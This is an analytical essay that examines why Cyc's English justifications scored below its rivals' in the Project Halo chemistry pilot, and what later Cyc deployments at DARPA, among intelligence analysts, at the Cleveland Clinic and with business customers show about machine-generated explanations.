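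The comparison between systems still has some value because the same three people graded all of them. A professor who disliked long explanations would have marked down every system that produced them. According to UT-Austin, all three graders ranked the systems in the same order overall. The page reports statistical significance at 95% confidence or better but doesn't specify which differences the team tested. I'd trust the order of the systems most, the size of the gaps between them less, and any single percentage least.

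The disagreement is understandable, because there was no agreed way to mark an explanation written by a machine. AP graders have guidelines for students' work, but no student repeats the same argument word for word several times in one answer. Nobody had tried to coordinate the professors' standards, so each had to decide whether to take off points once for this repetition or every time, and whether a correct explanation deserved the full point if the relevant law was on the fourth page. Vulcan later considered training future graders to mark more consistently.

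### What the graders wrote about Cyc

The professors also wrote comments on the printouts. The participants cited "calculations are correct but once again buried" and "not well focused" as typical of the remarks on Cyc. In the first comment, the grader accepted the chemistry and objected only that it was hard to find. "Once again" suggests that the grader had run into the problem before.

Some of Cyc's justifications ran to more than 16 pages. Even at 300 words a page, that is nearly 5,000 words for an explanation worth at most one point. One grader commented that no question on the exam needed more than half a page of reasoning.

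The graders complained that all three systems gave repetitive arguments and proofs that took a long time to get to the point, and Cyc's explanations were an extreme example. Barker and colleagues report that graders found SRI's explanations too long more often than too shallow. When a passage appeared several times with small variations, the graders wanted one general statement that covered every case.

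Some of the comments were about exam conventions and had little to do with logic. One grader expected a calculation to be laid out as a student would write it, with the setup first, then the numbers, then the solution. A proof tree contains the same information, but not necessarily in that order. A system could lose points for not following AP chemistry conventions, even if a reader from another field would have found its explanation clear.

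Paper was also a bad medium for Cyc, because the professors got everything at once and couldn't open and close steps, as users could in Cycorp's later interfaces. The UT-Austin paper partly attributes the points lost for wordiness to this lack of interaction, though it also describes explanation as needing basic research.

The participants, who included Cycorp's own staff, blamed the format only in part. They judged Cyc's explanations extremely wordy and wrote that experts in the subject often couldn't understand them. The experts were chemistry professors reading about first-year chemistry, and the derivations were nearly always correct.

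## Why did Cyc's explanations score below its rivals'?

All three Halo systems built their explanations from a record of the rules and facts behind each answer. SRI's and Ontoprise's systems printed a step only if someone had written English for it in advance. Cyc could already put any step into English, so it printed every step its filters didn't remove. This difference probably accounts for most of what the professors disliked about Cyc's justifications. Other causes may have contributed, and the published results only partly separate their effects.

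### SRI's method: ions in sodium hydroxide

SRI's system ran on a reasoning program called the Knowledge Machine, or KM, which records the rules behind every conclusion it reaches. Barker and colleagues write that reciting those rules gives readers too much uninteresting detail, such as how the program handled variables or converted units. So for each conclusion worth explaining, an engineer wrote an explanation frame with three parts:

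- entry text, which the system prints first
- a list of dependent facts, whose own explanations go in the middle
- exit text, which the system prints last, with the values filled in

One example is the concentration of ions in a solution of sodium hydroxide. The rule is that a strong electrolyte, a substance that splits up completely in water, gives the maximum concentration of ions. Its frame lists one dependent fact, whether the substance is a strong electrolyte, and that fact has a frame of its own. The printed explanation goes roughly like this:

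1. A strong electrolyte gives the maximum concentration of ions. (Entry text.)
2. Is sodium hydroxide a strong electrolyte? (Start of the dependent fact's explanation.)
3. Strong acids and strong bases are strong electrolytes.
4. Sodium hydroxide is a strong base, which makes it a strong electrolyte.
5. So sodium hydroxide is a strong electrolyte. (End of the dependent fact's explanation.)
6. The concentration of ions is 1.00 molar. (Exit text.)

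This is easy to follow, but step 5 repeats step 4, and the number in step 6 is unexplained. Presumably the solution itself was 1.00 molar, which the reader has to work out.

The system could reuse a frame in any proof that needed the same conclusion, so the engineers didn't have to foresee whole explanations, but they did have to decide what to put into sentences. The knowledge base covered about 150 chemical laws and 65 terms. A single law could take as many as 40 rules in KM, but a frame could cover it in two or three sentences.

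SRI's staff also wrote a frame for each exam question. Question 9 asked what happens when solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide mix. Its frame lists three things to explain: the type of reaction, its products, and whether any product is a precipitate, a solid that drops out of the solution. The teams encoded the questions after Vulcan had released the exam, so whoever outlined this explanation had already read the question. The participants describe nothing similar for Cyc, which built its explanations from the proof tree.

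### Ontoprise's method: the strength of an acid

Ontoprise's system ran its inference engine twice. The first run answered the question and logged the proof. The second run applied a separate set of explanation rules to that log.

Angele and colleagues illustrate this with a question about an acid's dissociation constant, Ka, which measures how readily the acid gives up hydrogen ions. The solution is 0.2 molar and has a pH of 3. The calculation is short:

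```
[H+] = 10^(-pH) = 10^(-3) = 0.001
Ka   = [H+] × [A-] / [HA]
     = 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.000005
```

Here [H+] is the concentration of hydrogen ions, [A-] is the concentration of the negative ions left behind, and [HA] is the concentration of the acid. The first two are equal because each molecule that splits produces one of each ion.

The log contains more numbers than the explanation does. The middle column gives the likely meaning of each one:

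| Value in the log | Likely meaning | In the printed explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | The pH | Yes |
| −3.0 | The pH with its sign reversed | No |
| 0.0010 | The concentration of hydrogen ions | Yes |
| 0.0000010 | That concentration multiplied by itself | No |
| 0.2 | The concentration of the acid | Yes |
| 0.00000499 | Ka | Yes, rounded to 0.0000050 |

The person who wrote the explanation rule left out the two intermediate results and rounded the answer. They also added the general formula and a sentence on why the two ion concentrations are equal. The engineers wrote explanation rules only for the steps they considered important, which were often laws from the textbook. Purely technical steps, such as translating one representation of a substance into another, had no text, so they never appeared in the explanations.

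The written text doesn't mention an approximation that a chemist might want to know about. The calculation treats the acid as still 0.2 molar after some of it has split up, when the true figure is 0.199. This changes Ka by only half a percent, but the same shortcut causes serious errors in other problems. One free-form exam question was about why chemists use such approximations and when they fail. The participants singled it out as one of five questions that all three systems failed badly.

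Ontoprise wrote 138 rules for explanations, compared with 345 for answering questions. The team had planned to do more with the second run, such as removing repetition and adapting explanations to the reader, but ran short of time and mostly filled in templates.

### Cyc's method: printing whatever the filters let through

Cyc's generation templates could already express every step, so Cycorp's team spent much of its work on explanations trying to make the filters stricter. According to the participants, the filters were still too weak.

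We can see the effect by imagining the acid problem without good filters. Cyc's own wording would differ, but an unfiltered justification might read:

1. The pH of the solution is 3.
2. The negative of 3 is −3.
3. Ten to the power of −3 is 0.001.
4. So the concentration of hydrogen ions is 0.001 molar.
5. The acid releases one negative ion for each hydrogen ion.
6. So the concentration of negative ions is also 0.001 molar.
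7. The product of 0.001 and 0.001 is 0.000001.
8. The quotient of 0.000001 and 0.2 is 0.000005.
9. So the acid-dissociation constant is 0.000005.

Every line is true, but only step 5 contains chemistry a student might not know, and that step is in the middle of the arithmetic. The formula that explains the purpose of the calculation is missing. A real proof would also include the rules behind each step. The participants said arithmetic was a particular problem for Cyc, and conceded that most readers can't stand to see every mathematical step.

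When an engineer at SRI or Ontoprise overlooked a step, the explanation therefore came out shorter or didn't come out at all. Ontoprise lost points on multiple-choice question 2, for example, because nobody had written the explanation rules it needed. Cyc's explanations instead got longer when an engineer at Cycorp overlooked a type of step. The graders wanted half a page at most, so they noticed this kind of mistake most often.

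### Did Cyc need chemists?

SRI employed four chemists, while Cycorp and Ontoprise employed none. The chemists condensed the 70 textbook pages into a 35-page list of terms and laws, tracing the reasoning backwards from each conclusion so that the engineers could encode it. They also checked whether the system's output was correct and easy to understand, which gave SRI an advantage because other chemists would grade it.

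But the lack of chemists can't explain why Cyc's explanations scored below Ontoprise's. Ontoprise's engineers learned the chemistry themselves, largely from the textbook's worked examples, yet graders gave the explanations they wrote about as many points per correct answer as SRI's, and more than Cyc's.

Chemists might also have raised Cyc's justification score by helping it get more answers right. According to *Project Halo*, Semantic MediaWiki's web page on the project's history, the systems failed mainly because the engineers who encoded the textbook didn't understand enough chemistry. Even SRI's engineers, who had chemists to ask, told their system that only positive ions can be Lewis acids, which any chemist would know is false. More than half of the gap between Cyc's and SRI's justification scores seems to come from Cyc's wrong or missing answers, so the lack of chemistry knowledge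 may have mattered more than anything about Cyc's English.

### Exam conventions and awkward English

The graders applied the same exam conventions to all three systems, but these could still hurt Cyc more, because people who write explanations by hand can follow them. Ontoprise's explanation rule for Ka, for example, gives the equation, substitutes the numbers and rounds the result; the graders complained elsewhere about answers with too many digits. Cyc's templates had to work in any subject, so they couldn't follow AP chemistry conventions unless someone added them.

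The participants also described Cyc's English as somewhat clumsy, which they attributed to its automatic construction. This probably lowered Cyc's scores somewhat, but its rivals' English was awkward too. SRI's explanations scored highest, even though the one for the air bag question contains the phrase "the oxidation state(s) is/are (0)". The graders seem to have tolerated awkward sentences when there were few of them.

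The effects of awkwardness and length are hard to separate, though. A reader who could get through half a page of clumsy sentences might not manage sixteen pages of them. The participants didn't establish whether the experts who couldn't understand Cyc's explanations had trouble with single sentences or only with the whole.

### Proving the other options wrong

On multiple-choice questions, Cyc first tried to prove one of the five options correct. If it couldn't, it tried to prove options wrong and returned those that were left. Sometimes more than one was left, which produced the answers with several letters that earned no credit.

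This strategy also made justifications longer, because ruling out the other four options takes four proofs, when showing that (d) is correct takes only one. The graders complained about explanations that refuted every wrong option without showing why the right one was right.

But Cyc wasn't the only system that worked by elimination. Angele and colleagues describe encoding some multiple-choice questions so that the system looked for the correct option directly, and others so that it marked every option it could rule out and returned the one that remained. As with SRI's frames, staff at SRI and Ontoprise read each question and fixed the approach in advance, while Cyc's program had to find one by itself.

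Eliminating wrong options can sometimes help explain an answer. The correct answer to question 9 was (d), that nickel hydroxide will precipitate. SRI's explanation first concludes that the reaction's products are nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate. But option (c) reads "Nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate will be produced", so a student who had chosen (c) would think the explanation had proved them right. A chemist could object that the sodium and nitrate ions stay dissolved, so no sodium nitrate really forms, but SRI's text doesn't mention this. A sentence refuting (c) would have been useful.

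Elimination can't account for all the complaints about Cyc, because it affected only the multiple-choice section, which made up 50 of the 168 graded parts. One complaint was that correct calculations were "once again buried", and most of the calculations were in the detailed-answer section, where there were no options to refute.

### Which causes can we separate?

The comparison with Ontoprise rules out a lack of chemists as the main reason for the lower quality of Cyc's explanations. SRI's use of "is/are" suggests that awkward wording alone wasn't enough to earn an explanation a low score. The evidence for weak filtering is stronger, because the graders' comments, the participants' own diagnosis and the length of the output all support it.

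Better filters would have removed the printed arithmetic, so it isn't really a separate cause. Elimination is partly a separate cause, because a filter could have cut each refutation to a line but couldn't have supplied a direct proof that Cyc hadn't found.

We can't determine from the scores how much arithmetic, refutations and exam conventions each contributed, because the gap is too small. Once we correct for wrong and missing answers, Cyc's explanations were only about 8 points out of 168 behind SRI's. Losing half a point on each of 16 explanations would produce the whole gap, and any one of the three causes could have led to that loss.

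Separating the causes would have required showing graders the same proof in several versions, for example with and without the arithmetic. Comparing Cyc's marks for direct proofs with its marks for proofs by elimination, question by question, would also have helped.

### Sorting the lost points

Before the exam, Vulcan and the three teams agreed on a list of ways such a system could fail, designed to apply to any of the three technologies. Afterwards they assigned every lost point to a type of failure. They drew three broad lessons: the systems had often represented the chemistry wrongly, all of them had trouble explaining their answers, and it was still difficult to balance how much a logical language can express against how fast a system can reason with it.

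The participants admitted that their failure categories needed to be finer and more precise. Angele and colleagues, for example, put most of the failures in both the answers and the explanations of Ontoprise's system under "modeling error". This category covers the typo that suppressed one explanation, which takes a minute to fix, the rules that nobody had written for another, and a missing part of the chemistry that might take weeks to add.

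SRI's system also lost explanation points for a reason that better filters wouldn't fix. In some cases the graders wanted to see how to derive an equilibrium constant, a number describing how far a reaction goes, but the system had looked it up as a stored fact and had no proof to print. Cyc would presumably have had the same problem with its own stored facts, however good its English was.

The participants concluded that building explanations directly from a proof is neither simple nor very successful, especially when the reasoning wasn't designed with explanation in mind, and Cyc was the clearest example of this.

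### The case for Cyc's approach

Cycorp had a good defence against the lower scores, since the graders rarely found an error in Cyc's justifications. The participants wrote that the graders seemed to value conciseness more than correctness or completeness. A user who needs to check an answer, not just grade it, may find a long, accurate explanation more useful than a short one with gaps.

Cyc's text was also tied more closely to its reasoning. Barker and colleagues admit that their engineers had to write many rules twice, once in KM and once in English, and that KM couldn't check that the two agreed. An explanation could even cite facts the system hadn't used. If an engineer corrected the rule about strong electrolytes but forgot to change the entry text, the system would calculate with the new rule and print the old one, and a grader who saw only the printout might give it full marks. Cyc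 translates the formula itself, so correcting a rule also changes the explanation, though a bad template can still mistranslate the formula.

The most important argument for generating English automatically was scale. One of SRI's engineers spent about three months writing the explanation text, out of roughly 28 person-months for the whole knowledge base. That was manageable for 215 laws and terms, but at the same rate, 100,000 of them would take one person more than a century. Automatic English looks like the only realistic choice for a project that aims to cover all of common sense.

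The pilot gave little support to the idea that a larger knowledge base would perform better. The participants put Cycorp's at about a hundred times the size of its rivals', but Cycorp couldn't demonstrate any measurable advantage from the extra knowledge. The knowledge base's size was one reason Cyc was slow. Cycorp also hadn't yet shown that it could merge the new chemistry knowledge back into the full Cyc.

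Much of the added material was there to generate English, so it would not have helped with chemistry, and 70 pages of a textbook are a poor test of a system whose main strength is breadth. But the free-form questions were supposed to reward general knowledge, and Cyc did badly on them. The participants concluded that Cyc's approach "may eventually scale and generalize", while SRI's gave the best results, though it was unclear whether that approach could scale at all.

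### Did hand-written explanations scale?

The next phase of Project Halo, which Vulcan started in 2004, offers some evidence on SRI's side of this question. Vulcan again paid several teams to build prototypes. According to Gunning and colleagues, the best was AURA, which came from the same three organisations as SRI's pilot system and also used KM.

The pilot had cost about $10,000 per textbook page, partly because engineers had to encode everything. In AURA, experts with a graduate degree in physics, chemistry or biology entered the knowledge themselves after about 20 hours of training. Other people, with at least a high school education, took 4 hours to learn how to ask it questions.

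AURA's interface included a tool for writing explanations, next to the tools for entering equations and tables. People still had to write the explanation text, but a chemist could now do it without going through an engineer. This removed one source of error from the pilot, but the duplication remained, because someone still had to keep the text and the logic in agreement.

AURA also made part of its knowledge readable without English sentences. An expert describes a concept by drawing a graph, such as a cell containing a nucleus that contains chromosomes. AURA stores the concept in the same form, so the user sees the knowledge it reasons with. The graph shows well what a cell contains, but it doesn't explain why a particular answer follows from it.

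The experts covered about 60 pages in each of the three subjects, or 15–20% of the AP topics. That is about two and a half times as many pages as in the pilot, and the material was more varied. This suggests that written explanations can extend to new subjects when the experts write them, but it is weak evidence about a knowledge base the size of Cyc, with millions of assertions on every kind of subject.

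### Replacing steps instead of deleting them

A program can look for groups of small proof steps and replace each group with one larger step that a person would recognise. This is a compromise between writing text for every rule and printing every step.

Deborah McGuinness and Paulo Pinheiro da Silva took this approach in the Inference Web, a set of tools for displaying proofs from different reasoning systems. Someone writes a pattern for a combination of low-level inferences, and the human-level inference that should replace it. The program makes the substitution wherever the pattern matches part of a proof. Barker and colleagues cite the Inference Web as relevant work, as do Angele and colleagues.

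In the imagined proof about the acid, for example, a pattern could match the multiplication in step 7 and the division in step 8 and replace both with a single line, the formula for Ka with the numbers filled in. That line is shorter than the original steps and closer to what the graders wanted. A filter could delete the same two steps, but then the answer would appear without any calculation.

Angele and colleagues had a similar plan for their second inference run. In their example, the system proved in three stages that a reaction forms a precipitate: the substances split into ions, some of the ions combine into an insoluble substance, and that substance drops out of the solution. An extra rule could summarise all three stages as one precipitation reaction. An expert would need only that summary, though a beginner might need all three stages.

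Patterns also take work to write, but one pattern can cover many proofs. A pattern for arithmetic would be useful in medicine as well as chemistry, so this remedy suits a system as broad as Cyc. A pattern for precipitation has to be written by someone who knows chemistry. Whoever writes a pattern must also make sure that the larger step follows from the smaller ones, or the explanation will no longer be faithful.

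Patterns would not resolve all of the graders' complaints. If a proof makes the same argument about five different acids, a pattern might shorten each argument but leave all five in the explanation. Barker and colleagues thought a system would have to reason about its own explanations to notice the repetition and make one general statement.

A pattern also can't describe a plan, because it only summarises steps already in the proof. One exam question asked how to find the strongest of several strong acids, given that all of them split up completely in water. A good answer describes a method, and all three systems failed the question. The participants suggested storing problem-solving methods explicitly, an idea from research on expert systems in the early 1980s, so that an explanation could begin with the strategy and then give the facts and rules.

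## Were Cyc's explanations tested in other projects?

In 1998, before the Halo project, experts in a DARPA programme graded explanations from a system built on Cyc, but the published results mix the marks for explanations with other marks. After Halo, Cycorp offered explanations to intelligence analysts, doctors and business customers. The published accounts of these projects describe speed, use and customers' opinions, but none reports a graded test of the explanations.

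| Project | What users saw | What the project reported | Separate result for explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA crisis questions, 1998 | Answers with reasons and sources | Experts' marks on several criteria | No, only combined marks |
| DARPA knowledge entry, 2000–2004 | Cyc's English versions of their own queries, and explained results | Facts and rules entered per hour | No |
| Terrorism knowledge base, about 2005–2006 | Answers with a written justification and links to sources | Size of the knowledge base | No |
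| Cleveland Clinic, from 2007 | A table of patients, with a justification for each on request | Time to a satisfactory answer | No |
| Business customers, to about 2021 | Recommendations and alerts with reasons | Customers' statements | No |

### The crisis questions of 1998

In the late 1990s DARPA paid for a programme to build very large knowledge bases quickly. *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project* (Cohen, Schrag and colleagues, 1998) describes one of the programme's tests, a set of questions about an imaginary crisis between Saudi Arabia and Iran. Two teams competed. One, led by the software company Teknowledge, included Cycorp and used the whole of Cyc. The other, led by the defence contractor SAIC, combined Cyc's most general concepts with other knowledge bases.

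The people who set the test also wrote model answers. One question was about the risks Iran would face if it closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, and one model answer was economic sanctions. The explanation for it was short:

1. Closing the strait would violate the norm of free passage at sea and harm the interests of many states.
2. Those states might impose sanctions, alone or together, to make Iran reopen it.
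3. The United Nations Security Council might authorise sanctions.

The model answer also cited a source, the Convention on the Law of the Sea. A Halo grader who wanted half a page at most would presumably have been happy with this answer.

In June 1998 the graders marked more than 1,500 answers by hand. They scored each answer from 0 to 3 on each of four official criteria: correctness, the quality of the explanation, the sources it cited, and how well the system had represented the question in its formal language. Optional criteria included whether a lay reader could understand the explanation. This was a more detailed way to judge explanations than Halo's single justification score.

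Cohen and colleagues give totals, the marks for correctness, and the lowest of the four official marks for each answer, but not separate marks for explanation. SRI's report on its work for the SAIC team, *Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000), also describes explanation quality as one part of a combined score.

We can still learn a little from the lowest marks. An answer with 3 for correctness, 1 for explanation, 3 for sources and 2 for representation has a lowest mark of 1. If the lowest mark is 2 or 3, the explanation must have earned at least that much. The team with Cyc reached a lowest mark of 2 or 3 about twice as often as its rival in every batch of questions, although neither did very well. But it also answered more questions, and a missing answer presumably got zero for everything, so the ratio exaggerates any advantage in the explanations.

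Cohen and colleagues also give a more detailed result, apparently for the Cyc-based system on practice questions that the teams had months to study. The system got full marks for correctness on about 70% of the questions, but full marks on all four criteria on only about 20%. So on about half of the questions, a fully correct answer lost points for its explanation, its sources or its representation of the question. Flaws in the explanations could account for nearly all of these cases or none of them.

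When the graders counted the optional criteria, the Cyc-based team's lead grew, which Cohen and colleagues attribute partly to how easily a lay reader could understand its explanations. There is no separate figure for lay intelligibility, so we don't know how large that advantage was. In Halo, by contrast, even experts often couldn't understand Cyc's explanations. This may be because questions about sanctions and threats have shorter proofs than chemistry problems, with no arithmetic to print.

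### Military experts and Cyc's paraphrases

From 2000 to 2004, DARPA also paid Cycorp to develop KRAKEN, a set of tools for experts to enter knowledge into Cyc without learning logic. Cycorp's final report on the project, *KRAKEN* (Matthews 2004), shows a justification of a chemistry answer that the same English generator produced in a "commercially funded project", presumably Halo.

KRAKEN's users had to read Cyc's English to check whether Cyc had understood them. In the final year's test, three experts with military experience described how to judge terrain before a battle. One step was to look for high ground near an avenue of approach, a route that an attacking force could take. The expert's own label for this step asked for high ground more than 0.25 and at most 18 kilometres from the route. Cyc's paraphrase of the formal query asked for values of AVENUE, TERRAIN and DISTANCE that met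 five conditions:

- AVENUE is an avenue of approach.
- TERRAIN is high ground.
- The shortest distance between them is DISTANCE.
- 18 kilometres are less than or equal to DISTANCE.
- DISTANCE is greater than 0.25 kilometres.

Matthews says that such paraphrases were somewhat clumsy but that the experts could understand them. However, the fourth condition is backwards. The expert wanted hills up to 18 kilometres away, but in the paraphrase they must be at least 18 kilometres away, which also makes the last condition pointless.

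Matthews doesn't mention the mismatch. The query may have contained the mistake, in which case Cyc's paraphrase was faithful and gave the expert a chance to catch it. Or the generator may have swapped the two sides, or someone may have miscopied the example. Each condition is easy to understand, but a reader who assumes the paraphrase matches the label can still miss the error.

The test didn't measure how often this happened. Cycorp counted the assertions each expert entered, which ranged from 522 to 969, at 40 to 52 an hour. Cycorp's own specialists entered 13 to 37 an hour over a similar period, though Matthews notes that their work may have been more complex. The previous year's test had also counted facts and rules. These figures show that experts could use the tools productively, which was the purpose of the project, but they don't measure whether the experts understood why Cyc gave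 a particular answer.

KRAKEN could also explain its results, such as why a certain hill would help a defender observe the enemy. In a questionnaire afterwards, the experts wrote mostly about entering knowledge. One complained that the tools weren't intuitive and asked for "military jargon or plain English". Another, the retired army officer Kerry Hines, had hoped that junior officers would compare their own analysis of a battlefield with Cyc's and learn which factors they had overlooked. Such a trial would have come close to measuring insight, but Hines wrote that the team ran out of time before entering enough knowledge to validate its ideas.

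### Justifications for intelligence analysts

Cycorp next built explanations into the Cyc Analytic Environment, a question-answering program for intelligence analysts. The program came with a terrorism knowledge base that drew on public sources. According to a 2006 Cycorp brochure, reproduced in Molina's course slides *Using Natural Language to Access to Data*, the knowledge base held more than 300,000 facts, covering over 2,700 terrorists, 800 groups and 14,000 attacks.

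Each fact had a source, such as a website or a government report, and analysts could choose which sources Cyc was allowed to use. According to the brochure, every answer came with a detailed justification in narrative form and links to all the sources that supported it.

Molina gives an example. An analyst asks which terrorist attacks after 2000 targeted government buildings in capital cities with more than a million residents. One answer is an attack on the Iranian embassy in Ankara on 26 March 2001. The explanation begins like this:

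1. The Iranian embassy in Ankara is an embassy.
2. An embassy is a type of government building.
3. Ankara is the capital city of Turkey.

An analyst would learn nothing from lines 1 and 3. Line 2 could be useful, although it looks just as obvious and Molina presents it as an example of common sense knowledge. It shows that Cyc counted a foreign embassy as a government building. An analyst studying attacks on governments in their own capitals might not want to include embassies, and could then reject this answer and ask a narrower question. Whether the line is useful depends on what the analyst meant by "government building", which Cyc can't determine from the proof.

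The brochure advertises the justifications but doesn't report analysts' experience of using them. Lenat and colleagues write that they had experimented with the program on terrorism and financial data and believed it was generally useful, but they give no measurements.

Cycorp had an opportunity to collect feedback from analysts. It took part in the Glass Box, a research project that recorded the information analysts used as they worked on unclassified tasks. An abstract on Grantome, a website that catalogues research grants, describes a related project's plan to get feedback on its prototypes this way, but not what the analysts thought.

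Cycorp's *Publications*, a list that runs to 2019, includes 2005 papers on the terrorism knowledge base and on Nooscape, a tool that helped analysts generate hypotheses and assemble evidence. No title on the list refers to a test of explanations, though a paper could still contain one.

### The Semantic Research Assistant

The Semantic Research Assistant (SRA), the Cleveland Clinic's system for answering doctors' questions, grew out of the program for intelligence analysts. It is the best-documented case of Cyc explaining its reasoning to people at work. Most of the documentation is the 2010 paper by Lenat and colleagues, and six of its eight authors worked at Cycorp.

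A doctor typed a question in English and chose from query fragments that SRA offered. SRA combined the fragments, searched the clinic's databases and returned a table of answers. The doctor could click on an answer to see its proof in English. A query that Lenat and colleagues call simple returned 1,132 answers, so nobody was likely to read every proof, but a doctor could check a few, especially for surprising answers.

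These justifications had a clear purpose, because the databases often didn't use the doctors' terms. Cyc had to supply the connection:

| What the doctor asks about | What the database contains | What Cyc has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A pericardial aortic valve | "Model9000IDE" | What kind of valve this model is |
| Mild valve regurgitation (a slightly leaking valve) | "valve_regurg 1+" | That 1+ means mild |
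| An isolated bypass operation | Basic facts about each operation | Which operations count as isolated |
| An enlarged left atrium | A diameter in centimetres | The cutoff for enlargement |

Each entry in the last column is a place where Cyc could be wrong even though the database was right. A doctor who sees only the table of patients can't tell which interpretation Cyc used.

#### The valve in the wrong place

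The justification for the patient whose record mentions only a Model9000IDE depends on two claims that Cyc adds: that the model is a pericardial aortic valve, and that implanting an artificial aortic valve means replacing the patient's aortic valve.

A doctor could check the claim about the model in the manufacturer's catalogue. The claim about implanting is false for the patients in the same paper's main example of a query, though it seems too obvious to check. The surgeon had replaced these patients' mitral valve, a different heart valve, with a pericardial aortic valve in the reverse position. Lenat and colleagues write that such operations were rare but did occur.

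For one of these patients, Cyc's reasoning would go wrong at the step from "the surgeon implanted an aortic valve" to "the surgeon replaced the aortic valve". Most of Cyc's rules allow exceptions, and this one may have had an exception for reversed valves, though the paper doesn't mention any. If it had none, the mistake would be in the step that a heart surgeon reading the explanation would be most willing to skip.

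#### A cutoff to disagree with

The rule for an enlarged left atrium is easier to question, because it contains a number. "Enlarged" is a vague word, and Cycorp's staff had to ask the clinic's physicians what they meant by it. The paper prints the resulting rule for women in CycL, and in plain English it amounts to this:

> If an evaluation of a female patient finds a left atrial diameter greater than 3.8 centimetres, the evaluation indicates left atrial enlargement.

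Suppose a woman and a man both have a left atrium that measures 4.0 centimetres. SRA would list the woman but not the man, because the cutoff for men is 4.2. A doctor who saw only the list might think SRA had missed the man. Cyc's justification for listing the woman would show the cutoff it had used for women.

The doctor could then disagree with the cutoff. A cardiologist might prefer one that accounts for the patient's height and weight, and might decide that a very tall woman with a 4.0 centimetre atrium doesn't belong in the study. The doctor would have a good reason to reject the answer even though the measurement was right and the deduction valid. Without the printed rule, the doctor couldn't tell that the answer depended on the choice of cutoff.

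An attentive reader could also find a gap in the rule. Lenat and colleagues describe 3.8 centimetres as the cutoff for adult women, but the rule they print has no age condition. It would apply the same cutoff to a ten-year-old girl, and could miss an atrium that was much too large for a child. This didn't matter if the clinic's records contained only adults, but a children's doctor who wanted to use SRA could spot the problem by reading a single justification.

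These examples show how a printed reason could help a doctor, but the paper doesn't report how often doctors opened the justifications or whether anyone rejected an answer because of one. Lenat and colleagues write that the justifications encourage users to trust the answers, but a doctor who trusts every answer because it comes with a justification would also trust the wrong ones.

### From weeks to minutes

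SRA's most impressive result was its speed. Before SRA, most new queries took one to ten weeks to answer to the physician's satisfaction. In 2010, with SRA, they took 5 to 50 minutes, or occasionally several hours. The clinic had handled about 300 new queries a year in the fields that SRA covered, and SRA processed more than 2,000 queries a week, but much of this increase came from rerunning fixed sets of queries, such as one of 275 for reports to the Society of Thoracic Surgeons.

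Cycorp later reported a different drop in the average time, from two weeks to between 2 and 5 minutes. In the 2010 paper, the starting average was about a month, based on email logs for 900 queries. The two accounts may cover different periods or kinds of query. All these numbers come from the people who built the system, but the improvement is so large that the differences hardly matter.

This improvement is in answering questions, though, because the measured time ended when the doctor had a satisfactory answer. Under the old process, a doctor explained the question to a colleague with medical training, who passed it to a database specialist, who wrote the query and sent back the results. If the doctor had left out a condition, or the colleague had misunderstood one, they started again. SRA saved time by letting the doctor do all of this directly, and it would have saved most of that time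 even if nobody could have opened a justification.

A justification might also have saved some time by showing a doctor that SRA had misread the question, but doctors had other ways to find out. SRA showed an estimate of the number of answers before the search and the first few answers while the search was still running. Lenat and colleagues write that users could often spot a mistake in the query from these early answers. To measure what the justifications contributed, the clinic would have had to compare the number of errors caught by doctors who could open them with the number caught by doctors who couldn't.

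### Why presentation mattered to the doctors

Cycorp's staff expected getting correct answers to be the difficult part, and thought of condensing, formatting and exporting them as a "frill". To their surprise, these features were among the biggest factors in whether and how much physicians used SRA directly. The paper gives no figures, and the finding is about answers in general, not explanations in particular. Still, it is some of the best evidence from a working Cyc system that correct output isn't enough, and it comes from people who had an incentive to emphasise the system's reasoning.

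The staff had already changed how SRA named the variables in a query because of users' comments. SRA used to rename them as the doctor refined the query, for example when it became clear that an "operation" had to be a valve replacement. The newer names were more accurate, but users wanted the names to stay the same, so more specific information alone no longer caused SRA to rename a variable.

Lenat and colleagues planned to shorten the answers next, "and especially the justifications". They wanted SRA to remove as much background knowledge as possible, which could have made them much shorter. Cycorp found that each query used hundreds of older pieces of Cyc's knowledge, though many of these helped SRA interpret the question and wouldn't have appeared in a proof.

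The plan was to give SRA a model of each user to help it choose which steps to remove. The model would cover what the user already knew, what details they liked to see, what they had asked recently and why they were asking. A researcher choosing patients for a study and a doctor deciding how to treat one person need different details. Cycorp had tried similar models with intelligence analysts and meant to collect the rules for doctors by interviewing them after they used SRA.

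This is a sensible response to the Halo graders' complaint about length, but it is risky because background knowledge can be wrong in unusual cases. The rule that implanting an aortic valve means replacing the aortic valve would probably be among the first omitted, and a doctor studying reversed valves would need to see it. A model of the user that took the purpose of the query into account could handle this, but it would have to detect that the purpose made an obvious rule doubtful. The paper presents all of this as future work, so it offers no evidence that shorter justifications helped doctors more.

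### Business customers and the latest evidence

Cycorp's overview from around 2021 describes explanations in several commercial systems. One monitored oil production for a large energy company and alerted engineers to certain conditions. With each alert, Cyc gave arguments for and against its hypothesis and explained the possible remedies in English. Cycorp reports that the system produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer real problems. Like the time savings at the Cleveland Clinic, these results are evidence of how good the system's conclusions were, but not of whether an engineer could recognise a false alarm by reading the arguments.

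The overview also quotes Jeriad Zoghby of Accenture, a consulting company that used Cyc for personalised recommendations. Zoghby says the step-by-step explanations enabled users to trust the system. Cycorp adds that its clients say seeing arguments on both sides helps them avoid traps such as looking only for evidence that confirms their existing beliefs. These statements are some evidence that customers valued the explanations. But Cycorp chose them for a sales document, and a user can trust a recommendation without being able to say when it would be wrong.

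Cycorp's overview is the most recent of these accounts, so none of them covers how people use Cyc's explanations in 2025 or 2026. The Halo pilot is the only test they describe that has a separate published score for Cyc's explanations.

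## What does a printed derivation leave out?

Cycorp's main argument for Cyc's explanations is based on how the system works, not on test results. According to Cycorp's overview, Cyc can always give a step-by-step account of how it reached a conclusion. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) write that a user should be able to keep asking "why?" and get more and more basic reasons, until only first principles and given facts are left. They say Cyc produces a complete trace of every argument it makes, with the source of each fact and rule, and can turn that trace into "somewhat stilted but readable" English.

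A proof tree records what supported an answer, but people who ask "why?" often want to know something else.

### The case for showing every step

Lenat and Marcus give the example of a parent who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the parent smiling? Their proof uses six common-sense rules, and in plain English it goes roughly like this:

1. The girl is the parent's daughter, and a daughter is one of a person's children.
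2. People love their children, so the parent loves her.
3. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the parent knows that she has taken her first step.
4. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
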